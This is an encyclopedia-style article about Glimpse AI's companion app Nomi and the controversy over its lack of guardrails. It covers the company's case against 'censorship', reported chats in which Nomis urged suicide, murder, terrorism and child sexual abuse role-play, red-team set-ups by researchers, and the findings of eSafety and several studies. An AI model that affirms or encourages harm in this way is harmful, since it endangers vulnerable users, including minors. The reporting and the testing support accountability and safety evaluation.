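# Glimpse AI, maker of Nomi, and the companion chatbot safety controversy

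## Glimpse AI, the Nomi app and the company's objection to filters

Glimpse AI is a small American software company that makes Nomi, an app in which people create artificial friends, partners and mentors and talk with them by text or voice. Nomi is a companion chatbot, meaning it is designed and sold as a friend or confidant rather than a tool for tasks. Each character is also called a Nomi. During 2025 a journalist, an academic, a child-safety group and a member of the public each documented Nomis encouraging suicide or violence. Competing apps have drawn similar complaints and, in some cases, lawsuits. Glimpse AI stands out for describing limits on what its chatbots write as censorship and arguing that crude limits would hurt some of the people whom the critics want to protect.

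### The company and its founder

Alex Cardinell, an AI engineer from Towson, Maryland, founded Glimpse AI in 2023, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Cardinell had earlier dropped out of Carnegie Mellon University to start technology companies. The best documented is Article Forge, which generates a long web article from a single keyword. In Vator's *Interview with Alex Cardinell, founder and CEO of Article Forge* (2022), Cardinell describes leading the research of seven machine learning engineers there and stresses that Article Forge trained its own language models, while nearly every competitor relied on OpenAI's GPT-3. Niche Pursuits' *Article Forge vs WordAi*, a second-hand source, reports that a Cardinell company named Cortx owns both Article Forge and the rewriting tool WordAi. Another Vator article credits Article Forge to researchers at Glimpse.ai, which suggests that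 the writing tool and the companion app shared a team at some point.

Nomi has no outside investors. Subscriptions fund it, and the starting capital came from the sale of an earlier business, as Cardinell explained in TechCrunch's *Nomi's companion chatbots will now remember things like the colleague*. Cardinell says this benefits users, who can trust that nobody will alter their companions overnight "because the VC got spooked". It also means that no investor can overrule the founder's opinions about filtering.

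Eileen Guo's 2025 investigation for MIT Technology Review, *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself*, cites market data showing about 120,000 downloads of Nomi, compared with 51 million of Character.AI, the market leader. Nomi's users spend an average of 41 minutes a day on it. Glimpse AI gave The Banner its own, higher figure, saying that more than a million people have tried a Nomi. Only the download figure comes from outside the company, but both could be correct, since people can also reach Nomi through a web browser and the counts may come from different dates.

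### How a user makes a Nomi

Setting up a Nomi takes a few minutes. According to *Nomi.AI*, a guide for parents from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, a new user gives a name, age and gender, then picks the Nomi's gender, name and appearance and the kind of relationship: friendship, romance, mentorship or something custom. The user also chooses key traits such as "affectionate", "confident" or "shy", which they cannot replace later, though the traits can develop over time. They can also write a backstory. The user and the Nomi can then chat, talk by voice, exchange photos and links, or join group chats with other Nomis.

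Memory is Nomi's main selling point. A language model on its own retains nothing between conversations, so a companion app has to store past exchanges and feed the relevant ones back in. Cardinell told TechCrunch that Nomis "remember everything" and that the hard part is choosing which memories to use. The software therefore takes an extra step before each reply, which Cardinell calls a "chain of introspection". If a user complains of a bad day at work, the Nomi may recall a colleague the user dislikes and ask whether that person was the cause. One woman with 23 Nomis said in Axios' *The AI boyfriend business is booming* (2024) that this memory was the key to her relationship with all of them.

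Users can also turn on "proactive" messages, which let a Nomi write first, perhaps to report something it "did" while the user was away. In a blog post that Guo quotes, the company describes the feature as giving Nomis "more agency to act and interact independently". The feature matters for safety because users receive these messages without typing anything first.

The free plan allows 50 messages a day, and a paid plan with voice calls costs $99 a year. Glimpse AI markets Nomi as "an AI companion with memory and a soul". The Daily Dot's *'I don't want fights'* reports that the slogan once included the word "uncensored", which the company seems to have removed. Nomi's App Store listing advertises companions with so much personality that "they feel alive".

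### Age limits and app stores

Glimpse AI says that Nomi is for adults only, but Google Play rated it for users aged 12 and over, according to *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* (2025), an article in The Conversation by an academic who tested the app. An earlier copy of Nomi's App Store listing shows a 17+ rating, which later became 18+. The company's own age check is weak. The Banner calls it an honor system, in which users simply confirm that they are 18 or older, and the academic got past it with a false birth date and a throwaway email address.

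The Conversation article also says that the app disappeared from Google Play for European users in 2024 "when the European Union's AI Act came into effect". The app may well have disappeared, but the Act could not have forced its removal that year, because it entered into force in August 2024 and its first prohibitions applied only from February 2025. Glimpse AI or Google may have acted early out of caution, or for an unrelated reason. Without a statement from either company, the cause is unconfirmed.

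### Where a guardrail can sit

A developer can intervene at several points between a user's message and a chatbot's reply. A guardrail is any measure at these points that keeps the chatbot from producing harmful output. People arguing about Nomi often group these measures together as "filters", but the company's objections apply far better to some than to others.

1. Before anyone uses the product, the developer can fine-tune the model, which means training an existing model further on examples of the behavior it wants. A model that has seen many good replies to despair will tend to write similar ones. This is only a tendency, and a long or strange conversation can pull the model away from it.
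2. At the start of each conversation the software can insert hidden instructions that tell the model what character to play and what to avoid. These are cheap to change. They also compete for influence with everything else in the conversation, including a backstory that the user wrote.
3. When the user sends a message, a filter can read it before the model does. The crudest filter is a list of forbidden words. A better one uses a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "mentions self-harm".
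4. When the model has drafted its answer, a second filter can read the draft before the user sees it, and discard it if it contains, say, instructions for suicide. The model can then try again.
5. Whatever the model writes, the software can add a crisis referral, a message that directs the user to a helpline. It can appear under the reply or beside the chat window, and it leaves the reply itself untouched.

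Glimpse AI has unusual freedom over the first of these. Nomi runs on an in-house model that the company built from several open-source models, as Axios reported in 2024, so no supplier such as OpenAI imposes its own usage rules on it. The Banner reports that the company programs Nomis to steer talk of crimes and sexual violence toward safer topics "without breaking character", which sounds like fine-tuning, hidden instructions or both. Character.AI similarly began to serve a separate version of its model meant to produce less sensitive or suggestive content.

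When Replika, an older companion app, removed erotic roleplay in 2023, users described companions that led them toward an intimate scene and then abruptly froze. Many took this as a rejection by someone they loved. That episode makes Cardinell's promise not to "radically change things" easier to understand.

### The company's case against filtering

The company's simplest argument against filters is about privacy and free expression. In a text quoted by an academic in The Conversation, the company claims that AI can live up to its potential only if it stays "unfiltered and uncensored". In Digital Trends' *Nomi is one of the most unsettling (and amazing) apps*, Cardinell reasoned that because nobody from the company walks into a customer's bedroom to say how to treat a human partner, the company should not impose its "subjective moral opinions" on private conversations with an AI either.

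The company's objection to filters is stronger when it concerns people in distress. Cardinell told TechCrunch that some users probably download Nomi at one of the lowest points of their lives, and that "the last thing I want to do is then reject those users". The argument is that people open up when they feel heard, and only then will they reconsider what they are about to do. Cardinell made a related point to The Daily Dot about users who had told their Nomis about their own abuse. A filter triggered by words associated with abuse will also flag survivors' accounts. When Guo asked about suicide, an unnamed representative wrote that word blocks and blanket refusals have "severe consequences of their own", and that the company instead keeps teaching the model to listen and care about the user, with a "core prosocial motivation".

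The argument is serious, and its premise about who uses such products is sound. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites a survey in which three in ten American adults said they use digital tools, including chatbots, for mental health. Some people will tell software what they have told no one else, and a canned refusal at that moment could well confirm their belief that nobody wants to listen. Cardinell told The Banner that members of the extended family died by suicide, so the question is also personal.

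In its statement to The Conversation, the company also said that multiple users had reported "very directly" that Nomi saved their lives. Cardinell told TechCrunch that Nomis had gotten some users out of situations in which they wanted to harm themselves, and that others had seen a therapist because a Nomi urged them to.

### What users and studies report

There is no good reason to think these users are lying, and many people describe milder benefits. A Virginia man in his sixties found companionship with a Nomi after his wife died. The Digital Trends reviewer modeled a Nomi on someone lost to cancer and felt comforted within a week, but found the experience "disturbingly cathartic". A university administrator in Illinois told The Banner that his Nomi girlfriend improves his marriage. His wife agreed that the marriage was strong but was "reluctant to give Nomi credit for that".

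Her caution applies more widely to testimony that Nomi has helped people. A company official introduced that administrator to the reporters, and the accounts of averted self-harm come through Cardinell or the company's statements. Satisfied users have more reason than harmed ones to write to a founder who answers them on Reddit and Discord, and users who died cannot write. This kind of testimony can establish that Nomi has helped some people, but not what share of users it has helped or how that number compares with the number harmed.

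Research on companion apps reports both benefits and harms, mostly without singling out Nomi. Hadero (2024), for the Associated Press, describes a Stanford survey of roughly 1,000 students who had used Replika for over a month. An overwhelming majority of them were lonely, a finding that describes the apps' users more than the apps' effects. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, name Nomi as one of several popular services. They cite research in which companions helped relieve loneliness, but also describe "profound risks". Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) gives the main figures from a survey of people in the US and the UK by the independent researcher Walter Pasquarelli. Nearly 80% of those aged 18 to 34 had some experience with chatbots for companionship, but fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI, and that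 was the highest share of any group. Pasquarelli also points to case studies in which long use deepened confusion, fear or psychological strain.

Even if every story of a saved life is true, the stories would show only that talking to a Nomi can help, which few critics deny, and not that the help depends on the absence of guardrails. A filter that blocked encouragement of self-harm would not have changed what a user read when their Nomi talked them out of it.

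### The censorship reply and its critics

The dispute became public through a support ticket that Al Nowatzki, a podcaster from Minnesota, sent to Glimpse AI in early 2025 after a Nomi told him to kill himself. Nowatzki deliberately pushes chatbots into absurd situations and was never at risk. He asked for a "hard stop" whenever suicide came up, or at least a message on each reply giving the American crisis line number, 988. A support specialist answered that "we don't want to put any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts", and added that the company cared about the seriousness of suicide awareness.

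Nowatzki wrote back that "these bots are not beings with thoughts and feelings" and that there is nothing morally wrong with censoring them. According to Guo, the specialist did not respond. In the Futurism article *When a Man's AI Girlfriend Encouraged Him to Kill Himself*, Harrison Dupré interpreted the exchange as a refusal to act and asked whether a highway guardrail censors the road. The company did not offer Nowatzki either of the things he had asked for, though "refusal" is a little strong for such a vague reply.

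The experts Guo consulted objected to the word "censorship" for different reasons. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who is suing Character.AI over a teenager's death and so has a stake in the question, argued that what Nomi calls censorship is just guardrails, the ordinary rules that keep harmful content out of a model's output. Jonathan May, who builds empathetic chatbots at the University of Southern California, objected because the word implies that a model has a self. May considered that implication "irresponsible" and thought that references to a soul in marketing went far beyond the norm.

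They are right about the model. Censorship wrongs a speaker, or an audience that wants to hear the speaker, and nobody at Glimpse AI has explained how a Nomi could be a wronged speaker. The user is more plausibly wronged, and the bedroom comparison is about the user. But the company already shapes the user's private conversations through its choice of training data and its "prosocial motivation," a moral opinion built into every reply. It also chooses to limit some content. Digital Trends found that Nomi allows explicit text but bars explicit images. So the company can object only to particular limits, not to limits as such, and each needs its own defense.

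The company's defense is a good argument against ending a chat when a user mentions suicide, since a desperate person would lose the one listener they had turned to, as Cardinell fears. But it does not justify omitting a crisis referral, because the conversation can continue afterward and the user can still say anything. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies chatbots and mental health at the MIT Media Lab, pointed out that social media sites and Google already show automatic messages of this sort, and called them "simple things that can be implemented". Referrals also serve the company's stated aim, since Cardinell is proud of the Nomis that sent their users to therapists.

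Glimpse AI could still object that a helpline number under every message, as in Nowatzki's version, would break the illusion or teach users to avoid certain words. The company may be right, which is a reason to design the notice carefully, perhaps placing it outside the chat and showing it only when a classifier detects a risk, and to measure how users respond.

A reply that urges suicide is still unsafe with a crisis line's number beneath it. To stop such replies, the company would need to filter the model's output, and here too its objection mostly does not apply. An output filter does not change the user's messages, and it can let a Nomi discuss suicide at length as long as the draft reply does not encourage it or explain how. Making that distinction is harder than matching words, and the filter will block some harmless replies and miss some harmful ones. But the alternative is to trust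 the model's training alone, and the best reason to doubt it comes from Cardinell, who told Axios in 2026 that sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, remains the hardest problem in companion AI because models have no "internal concept of truth" and affirm whatever a user tells them. Nowatzki had put it more bluntly the year before, calling his Nomi a "'yes-and' machine" that answers "Oh, great!" to everything, including the news that he was suicidal.

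## Recorded conversations in which Nomi encouraged harm

### Erin and Crystal

The Nomi that told Nowatzki to kill himself was named Erin. He had talked with it for five months as his romantic partner and turned their dates into podcast episodes. The story became a love triangle in which another woman shot Erin dead. Erin replied that it was dead and could no longer talk, so Nowatzki asked it to speak from the afterlife. He then wrote that he wanted to be where Erin was, and the Nomi approved.

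The conversation could be read as a ghost story until Nowatzki said explicitly that joining Erin meant killing himself. According to Guo, the Nomi still approved, suggested methods, became more specific when he pressed it lightly, and told him outright to do it when he asked for firmer encouragement. "I never reached a limit," Nowatzki said.

He posted screenshots on Nomi's Discord server, a chat forum for its users. A volunteer moderator took them down as too sensitive and sent him to the support desk, which gave him the reply about censorship. He also lost access to the server for a week without explanation. The company's representative told Guo that malicious users could still try to get around "Nomi's natural prosocial instincts", and that Glimpse AI welcomed reports so that it could harden Nomi against being "socially engineered". Cardinell did not answer detailed questions about what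 the company had done or whether it lets Nomis discuss suicide at all.

It is reasonable to suspect that Nowatzki socially engineered Erin's responses. A language model continues the text it is given, and a long story about a dead lover calling from beyond the grave tends to end with the survivor joining her in death. Nowatzki had the same worry, and in early February he tried again with a new Nomi, "Crystal", on default settings. He talked about despair and suicidal thoughts, and by his count the bot was recommending methods within six prompts. He also turned on proactive messages, and the next day he found two, one telling him to kill himself and a later one urging him not to second-guess the decision.

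Crystal gave much the same answers as Erin without a ghost story, months of history or personality traits picked by Nowatzki, so none of these was necessary. This suggests that the role-play did not cause Erin's answers. The repeat was still only one more conversation by the same man, who by then knew what he was looking for. A person can push hard in six messages, but has little room for elaborate manipulation.

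It is harder to blame the user for the proactive messages, which Nomi sends unprompted. Someone who had talked about suicide one evening and felt better by morning would have woken up to a message encouraging it. These messages should also be the easiest to check, since nobody is waiting for a reply while they are filtered. The company did not respond to Guo's questions about them.

Guo found several earlier reports on the Discord server, dating back to at least 2023, from other users whose Nomis had brought up suicide. In November of that year, one user wrote that a Nomi "went all in" on a suicide pact, then backed down when pressed and asked whether the user had been joking. These reports are limited evidence because they give only one side of a conversation, and the user who wrote the November post did not answer Guo. But nothing suggests that the users were running tests, and they posted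 on the company's own forum. The November post appeared more than a year before Nowatzki's ticket. The representative did not directly answer questions about how Glimpse AI had handled the reports.

### Characters set up to provoke

Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney, who has studied AI companions for years, wrote about Nomi in The Conversation. He decided to test Nomi himself after a member of the public emailed him extensive documentation of its harmful output, far beyond what earlier reports had described. He used the free plan on the web version and posed as a 45-year-old man. He created a character called "Hannah", described it as a minor, and turned on the settings for role-play and explicit content.

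The session lasted less than 90 minutes. The Conversation reports that the Nomi agreed to become even younger, took part in scenarios of sexual abuse, and encouraged him to abduct and abuse a child. When he feigned guilt and suicidal thoughts, it encouraged suicide. When he said he wanted to take others with him, it supported a terrorist attack and offered practical suggestions. It ended by calling for violence against racial and political groups. Ciriello later said the chatbot complied "without exception" and even escalated his requests (McLennan, *AI chatbots accused of encouraging teen suicide as experts sound alarm*, 2025). He gave his material to the police and had heard nothing back by August 2025.

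Samuel McCarthy, an IT professional from the Australian state of Victoria, posed as a 15-year-old to find out what protection Nomi gave under-age users. He gave his Nomi an interest in violence and knives, and recorded the screen. *'We should kill him'* (2025), a story by triple j hack, the youth program of the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes the conversation. When McCarthy wrote that he hated his father and sometimes wanted to kill him, the Nomi immediately agreed that they should. He said that this was real life and that his father was asleep upstairs, and it told him how to carry out the killing. It also sent him sexual messages after he had given his age, and urged him to injure himself. Nomi's management did not respond to the ABC.

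Both men set up their tests in ways that made harmful replies more likely, by giving a character an interest in knives or starting an explicit role-play. The tests can still show whether the app has any way to detect when the fiction has to stop. In Ciriello's case, it had to stop before the first message, because his character description combined a minor's age with a setting for explicit content. A check at that stage would not require interpreting a long conversation or guessing at anyone's motives.

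McCarthy gave the chatbot several reasons to stop role-playing, telling it that he was 15, that the situation was real, and that he was worried about going to jail. The Nomi used his age as an argument for the murder, saying he was too young to "fully pay" for it. It also suggested that he film the killing and post the video online. Henry Fraser, a law lecturer at Queensland University of Technology who researches AI regulation, also read the whole transcript, according to RNZ's *AI chatbot hatches murder scheme* (2025).

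### The Common Sense Media assessment

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, summarized a broader test in *AI Companions Decoded*, a release dated April 30, 2025. Researchers posed as teenagers and talked with companions on Character.AI, Replika and Nomi. Brainstorm, a mental health lab at Stanford's medical school, advised on the test plan and commented on the final report, according to *AI companions aren't safe for anyone under 18, states blockbuster report* (2025), Creative Collaboration's repost of a Mashable story. The companies declined to share information about how their models work.

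The researchers started from a published list of harms in relationships between people and AI. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), the separate report on Character.AI, lists the categories they tested across the apps: harassment and violence, manipulation and other wrongs within a relationship, false information, abuse and hate, and substance abuse and self-harm.

Common Sense Media rated social AI companions as a category "unacceptable" for anyone under 18. Character.AI received the same overall grade with three "unacceptable" scores on the group's eight principles, four "high" and one "moderate", because the group does not average the scores. Under its current method, described in *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, reviewers weigh how likely and how severe a harm is, and a severe harm that happens often enough determines the grade regardless of what the product does well.

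The severe harms from companion apps included sexual role-play with accounts that posed as minors, dangerous advice, and missed signs of mental illness. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* also objects to the apps' design because it encourages emotional dependence in young people who are still learning to tell such an attachment from friendship. The grade is therefore advice to parents about a kind of product, and it does not measure how a Nomi treats an adult.

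Readers can easily mistake findings about Nomi's competitors for findings about Nomi. The most quoted ones, a recipe for a chemical weapon and a chatbot's encouragement of a solo camping trip by a user with signs of mania, both came from Character.AI, according to Harrison Dupré's *Stanford Researchers Say No Kid Under 18 Should Be Using AI Chatbot*. A Replika chatbot told a tester to ignore friends who worried about how much the tester talked to it.

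The Nomi exchange that reporters picked out is far milder than anything Nowatzki or McCarthy recorded, though the Nomi's reply was possessive and a bad thing to tell a teenager. In Duffy's CNN report, *Kids and teens under 18 shouldn't use AI companion apps*, a tester posing as a teenager asked whether being with a real boyfriend was unfaithful to the Nomi. The Nomi answered that "being with someone else would be a betrayal of that promise", referring to a promise of "forever". It also mentioned "a magical cabin in the woods", which suggests that the two had been role-playing.

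In *Why AI 'Companions' Are Not Kids' Friends*, Steyer (2025), the chief executive of Common Sense Media, says that testers easily got past Nomi's age gate and that all the platforms, including Nomi, gave in to users' requests regardless of the potential for harm. Common Sense Media attributes other findings, including sexual role-play that described under-age boys, only to "some companions".

Cardinell agreed with the main recommendation, telling Duffy that children should not use Nomi "or any other conversational AI app" and that he supported stronger age checks as long as users stayed anonymous. He sent Harrison Dupré a screenshot in which a Nomi talks with a user who shows signs of psychosis and has stopped taking medication. The Nomi expresses worry, warns that stopping can be dangerous and urges the user to see a doctor. Like Nowatzki's evidence, the screenshot shows one conversation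 that somebody chose to share. The two are compatible because an app can give good advice in one chat and terrible advice in another.

The company did not respond to the results of the assessment, according to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots—under force of law, assessment says* (2025). Robb's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a set of slides that postdates November 2025, still lists Nomi as "unacceptable" for minors and describes its age limit as having "no effective enforcement". The slides do not mention new tests.

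### The jailbreak defence

Glimpse AI gave its fullest response to these investigations in a statement to The Conversation. It argued that all major language models "can be easily jailbroken", meaning that a determined user can get them to produce content their developers meant them to refuse. It said that if someone had coerced a Nomi into writing harmful content, that did not reflect its "intended or typical behavior". Because The Conversation had declined its request for evidence, the company concluded that Ciriello had made a "bad-faith jailbreak attempt". The Conversation replied in an editor's note that it had sent a detailed summary but withheld the full transcript to protect the author's confidentiality and limit its legal liability.

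The company's complaint is fair, since a summary does not show how often the chatbot hesitated or how hard Ciriello pushed, and an engineer needs the exact messages to fix a failure. But its conclusion does not follow, because a publisher has obvious reasons not to send out a transcript of sexual role-play about a child, even if the person who produced it acted in good faith. Glimpse AI could also have tested a similar character based on the summary. It probably had the conversation on its servers, since Nomis remember past chats, although searching for one user's messages would have raised a privacy problem.

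Even if Ciriello acted in bad faith, it would make little difference to his case or the others. None of the three men describes disguising a request or telling the model to ignore its instructions, which are common jailbreak techniques. Ciriello wrote a character description and chose two settings, McCarthy added an interest, and Nowatzki's second test used the defaults. The app offers these controls to every user.

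A chatbot also cannot detect why someone is typing. A suicidal person who asks for encouragement may well send the same messages as a podcaster testing the software, and could receive the same replies. The defence fails for Crystal. It works best for Erin, where months of strange fiction came first, and for the most extreme parts of Ciriello's session, which few people would reach by accident.

Every model has this weakness against determined attackers, but models differ greatly in how they treat people who are not attacking them. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play six people in suicidal crisis across 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A second model flagged harmful behavior in the chatbots' replies, using definitions that clinical experts had reviewed. Replika and three Character.AI characters averaged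 15.1 flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4.

Those two still drew at least one flag in almost half of their conversations, so the company is right that no model is perfect. Grok 4.3, a general-purpose chatbot, did about as badly as the companion apps, so product category alone does not explain the results. The gap between 1.4 and 15.1 suggests that developers have a lot of control over the outcome, though Liao and colleagues did not test Nomi.

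### How often it happens

Conversations like these show what Nomi could produce but not how often ordinary users encounter it, because the testers were trying to get harmful replies and journalists don't write stories about chatbots that refuse to give them. The closest thing to a rate for Nomi comes from Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*. Clark, of Boston University, posed as three troubled teenagers in conversations with ten chatbots, and each teenager asked for approval of two bad ideas. One girl wanted to "cross over" and join her AI friends in eternity, a euphemism for suicide. A 14-year-old boy wanted to take a knife to school and was thinking about dating a 24-year-old teacher.

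Nomi approved five of the six ideas, more than any other chatbot. Six of the ten chatbots approved only one. No chatbot endorsed trying cocaine, so Nomi must have endorsed everything else, and it must have been the only one to accept the knife, with the caveat that the boy use it as a last resort. Clark's tables add up to 20 approvals, but the text gives 19 and a lower average for the two companion apps. If the text is right, Nomi approved four ideas, still the most of any chatbot.

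The girl's plan to join her AI friends resembles Nowatzki's story about Erin. Clark doubts that the chatbots that supported her understood what she meant, whereas Nowatzki had told his Nomi what he meant. Clark also reports that all ten chatbots, including Nomi, firmly opposed self-harm when a teenager raised it openly. Crystal did the opposite, but Clark's result shows that Nomi does not encourage suicide every time the subject comes up. The responses may have differed because Clark asked the Nomi to act as a therapist, because the company changed the model between the tests, or because the same model answers differently on different days.

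Clark's score also can't be taken as a rate for everyday use, because one researcher held one short conversation per scenario, praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them for a clear answer. Larger studies provide better numbers, but none for Nomi.

- Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, presented 25 chatbots with simulated teenage emergencies and reported the results by type of app. Pediatricians who did not know which chatbot had answered judged 22% of the companion apps' responses appropriate, against 83% for general assistants. Companion apps referred the teenager to specific help in 11% of conversations, against 73%. They also scored lower on empathy, supposedly their strength.
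- *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) covers Replika and Character.AI. On Character.AI, 35.7% of responses were harmful, most often when the chatbot mirrored and supported a user in a dangerous state of mind.
- *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, of whom 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The survey concerns chatbots in general and relies on what teenagers remember and how they interpreted it, but it does ask about ordinary use.

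The number of Nomi users who receive such messages depends on how many bring up suicide or violence and on how the app answers when they do. The tests provide evidence only about the app's answers. Cardinell himself believes that some users arrive in distress, which suggests that the number who bring up these subjects is not tiny.

None of the investigations identifies a person who came to harm after a Nomi's encouragement. ABC mentions an earlier triple j hack investigation, which heard that chatbots, "including ChatGPT and Nomi", had harassed young Australians or encouraged them to kill themselves. However, McLennan's report of that investigation mentions Nomi only in connection with Ciriello's tests, and it does not name the chatbots that the suicidal 13-year-old was using.

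### The August 2025 update

In August 2025 Cardinell told McLennan that a "core AI update" had addressed "many of the malicious attack vectors", so the reports about Nomi were "likely outdated". This differs from the defence in April, and it implies that the reports were once accurate.

ABC published McCarthy's recording about a month later but did not say when he made it. If he made it after the update, the update had failed to stop a Nomi from urging a self-described 15-year-old to commit murder. Otherwise, the recording is not evidence about the new version. Nobody appears to have published a retest of the updated app with any of these set-ups. A retest would take little work, since Crystal needed only six prompts.

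## What Glimpse AI told Australia's online safety regulator

On October 16, 2025, eSafety legally required Glimpse AI to explain how it had protected users, especially children, between July 1 and September 30 of that year. Cardinell had announced the "core AI update" in August, so the answers cover at least some weeks of the improved app. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, which eSafety published in March 2026, summarizes the answers and is the fullest account of Nomi's safeguards.

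### The notice and its legal force

Three other companion services, Character.AI, Chai and Chub AI, received the same notice. According to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, section 56(2) of the Online Safety Act 2021 allows the regulator to demand a one-off report on how a company meets the Basic Online Safety Expectations. These are the government's standards for the reasonable steps online services should take to keep Australians safe.

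Companies face no penalty for falling short of the Expectations, but the law requires them to respond to a notice. In October eSafety warned of penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026), a set of staff briefs later released under freedom of information law, gives the same sum as the maximum "per contravention". The two figures would be consistent if each day without a response counted as a new contravention. eSafety has previously fined Telegram A$957,780 for answering a notice 160 days late, but Telegram did not pay.

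eSafety wrote that its choice of these four companies did not show how worried it was about them compared with other services. It also did not test their answers, and it withheld some details. This is a bigger problem for the answers that flatter Glimpse AI than for those that embarrass it. The company had no motive to invent the absence of a safety team, but any company would like to say that it held back unsafe models. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, has since argued that company assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work and that regulators need powers to examine the systems themselves, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

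### Staff, crisis referrals and user reports

Glimpse AI had seven employees at the end of September 2025. None worked only on trust and safety (preventing and handling abuse), though the company said staff spent time on it. Character.AI had 37 people in trust and safety roles, including 16 moderators, and Chai reported 6.5.

The comparison is a little unfair to a company of seven people. By the download figures Guo cites, Character.AI is about 425 times larger than Nomi, so a safety team scaled to match would be less than a tenth of one person. The lack of automated safeguards is harder to excuse. When eSafety asked what happened after a service detected self-harm in a user's message, Character.AI said it directed the user to help, using a list of terms related to suicide and self-harm. Nomi did not direct users to help, although in early 2025 Nowatzki had asked for a message that would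 do so. By the company's own account, the gap remained for months after his complaint.

Nomi treated requests for pictures differently. If it detected a prompt for an image that might contain child abuse, self-harm or pornography, it told the user to stop and saved the prompt for future testing, but did not offer a helpline. This was close to the blunt refusal that the company had warned Guo about.

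Users who repeatedly tried to generate child abuse material received a seven-day suspension, which eSafety did not consider appropriate for unlawful material. Glimpse AI did not warn them that they might be committing a crime. It also did not state that it reported such material to the police or to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, to which US companies must report any they find. eSafety's definition of child abuse material covers text as well as images, so a role-play like Ciriello's would probably count. When the notice arrived, Nomi's terms of service mentioned unlawful material but did not specifically prohibit generating child abuse material or instructions for suicide.

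Glimpse AI received very few complaints. Worldwide, it confirmed two user reports about self-harm in the quarter and two about child abuse, compared with 642 and 1,527 at Character.AI. Adjusted for downloads, Character.AI's 642 self-harm reports would be equivalent to one or two at Nomi, so Nomi's low number is not suspicious in itself. But it is a poor measure of how often Nomis encouraged self-harm, because it includes only reports that the company confirmed as breaches of its own terms. People in despair are also unlikely to complain when a chatbot has just offered the encouragement they asked for.

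### Which models had checks

Nomi runs on several models, some of which handle images or video. eSafety published percentages instead of the number of models. About 17% were proprietary, 67% were unmodified commercial models, and 17% were models that members of an online community had fine-tuned and shared.

The smallest total that fits these figures is six models, split into one, four and one. Twelve would also fit, and eSafety's mention of a "main" proprietary model might suggest a second one, but six seems more likely for a company with seven employees. The numbers in parentheses below assume six.

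| Type of material | Models with no check on prompts | Models with no check on outputs, according to eSafety's text | Models with no check on outputs, according to eSafety's chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| New child abuse material | 33% (2) | 50% (3) | 50% (3) |
| Self-harm | 50% (3) | 17% (1) | 83% (5) |
| Pornography | 50% (3) | 33% (2) | 67% (4) |

Half of Nomi's models, including the company's own, therefore received prompts about self-harm without a check. The share of conversations without a check could be much higher than half, because the company's own model may write the text replies, as Axios' description of Nomi suggests. If so, no separate tool checked what users typed to their companions for self-harm. Glimpse AI also told eSafety that it used keyword lists on some of its image and video models, which also suggests that text messages went unchecked. This gap would help explain the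 missing crisis referrals, because nothing would have flagged the messages that called for them.

The figures for outputs matter even more, because an output check could have stopped Crystal's messages before Nowatzki saw them. But eSafety contradicts itself on these figures. Its text gives 17% as the share of models *without* an output check for self-harm, while the description of its chart gives 17% as the share *with* one. The pornography figures have the same problem.

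The chart seems more plausible. It shows Glimpse AI checking more models for child abuse material than for anything else, which matches its checks on prompts. The text says it checked five models for self-harm but only three for child abuse, which would be an odd set of priorities. This is weak evidence, though, and the discrepancy may matter less than it appears to. eSafety's text adds that the models without output checks included the "main proprietary model", but it is unclear whether this applies to self-harm or only to pornography. If it applies to self-harm, the model that probably writes Nomi's replies had no output check for it in either version.

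Glimpse AI could not give eSafety a current error rate for the checks it did have. It said that error rates for some tools had been available over a year earlier but were no longer recorded, and that it did not know the rates for others. In some cases it said it verified that a tool worked by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail.

### Training on users' conversations

Glimpse AI told eSafety that it does no pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns language from an enormous body of text. Instead, it fine-tunes a model that someone else has trained. The company therefore had no control over the original model's training data, but it did choose the data for fine-tuning, which included its users' conversations. It used both individual and collective chat histories to improve replies and fine-tune future models, as did Character.AI and Chai.

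eSafety's concern is that harmful conversations could teach a later model to produce more of them. Glimpse AI said that it used a classifier to detect child abuse and self-harm during reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training in which people rate or compare a model's answers. That is a sensible precaution, but without an error rate it is impossible to tell how many bad conversations got through. A classifier could easily miss a story like Erin's, in which suicide first came up as a reunion.

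The practice also weakens Cardinell's comparison of a chat with a Nomi to a couple's bedroom. The company is using private conversations to shape how everyone's Nomis behave, even if an algorithm learns from them without any employee reading them.

### The answers and the objection to censorship

Glimpse AI described more limits to the regulator than its public objection to censorship would suggest. It used classifiers and keyword blocklists on some models. It blocked certain words and descriptions to stop users from creating characters who presented as minors, and it did not let users share their characters. It red-teamed some models, and it tested its own model with thousands of beta testers to look for child abuse and self-harm. It said it held back models that failed red-teaming checks for self-harm.

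If these claims are true, the company was doing more than its support desk told Nowatzki. But Ciriello had created a character described as a minor by April 2025, so the block on such characters either came later or did not work in his case. Beta testers who use an app normally may also never send the messages that expose its worst behavior, so a model could pass beta testing and still fail Nowatzki's test.

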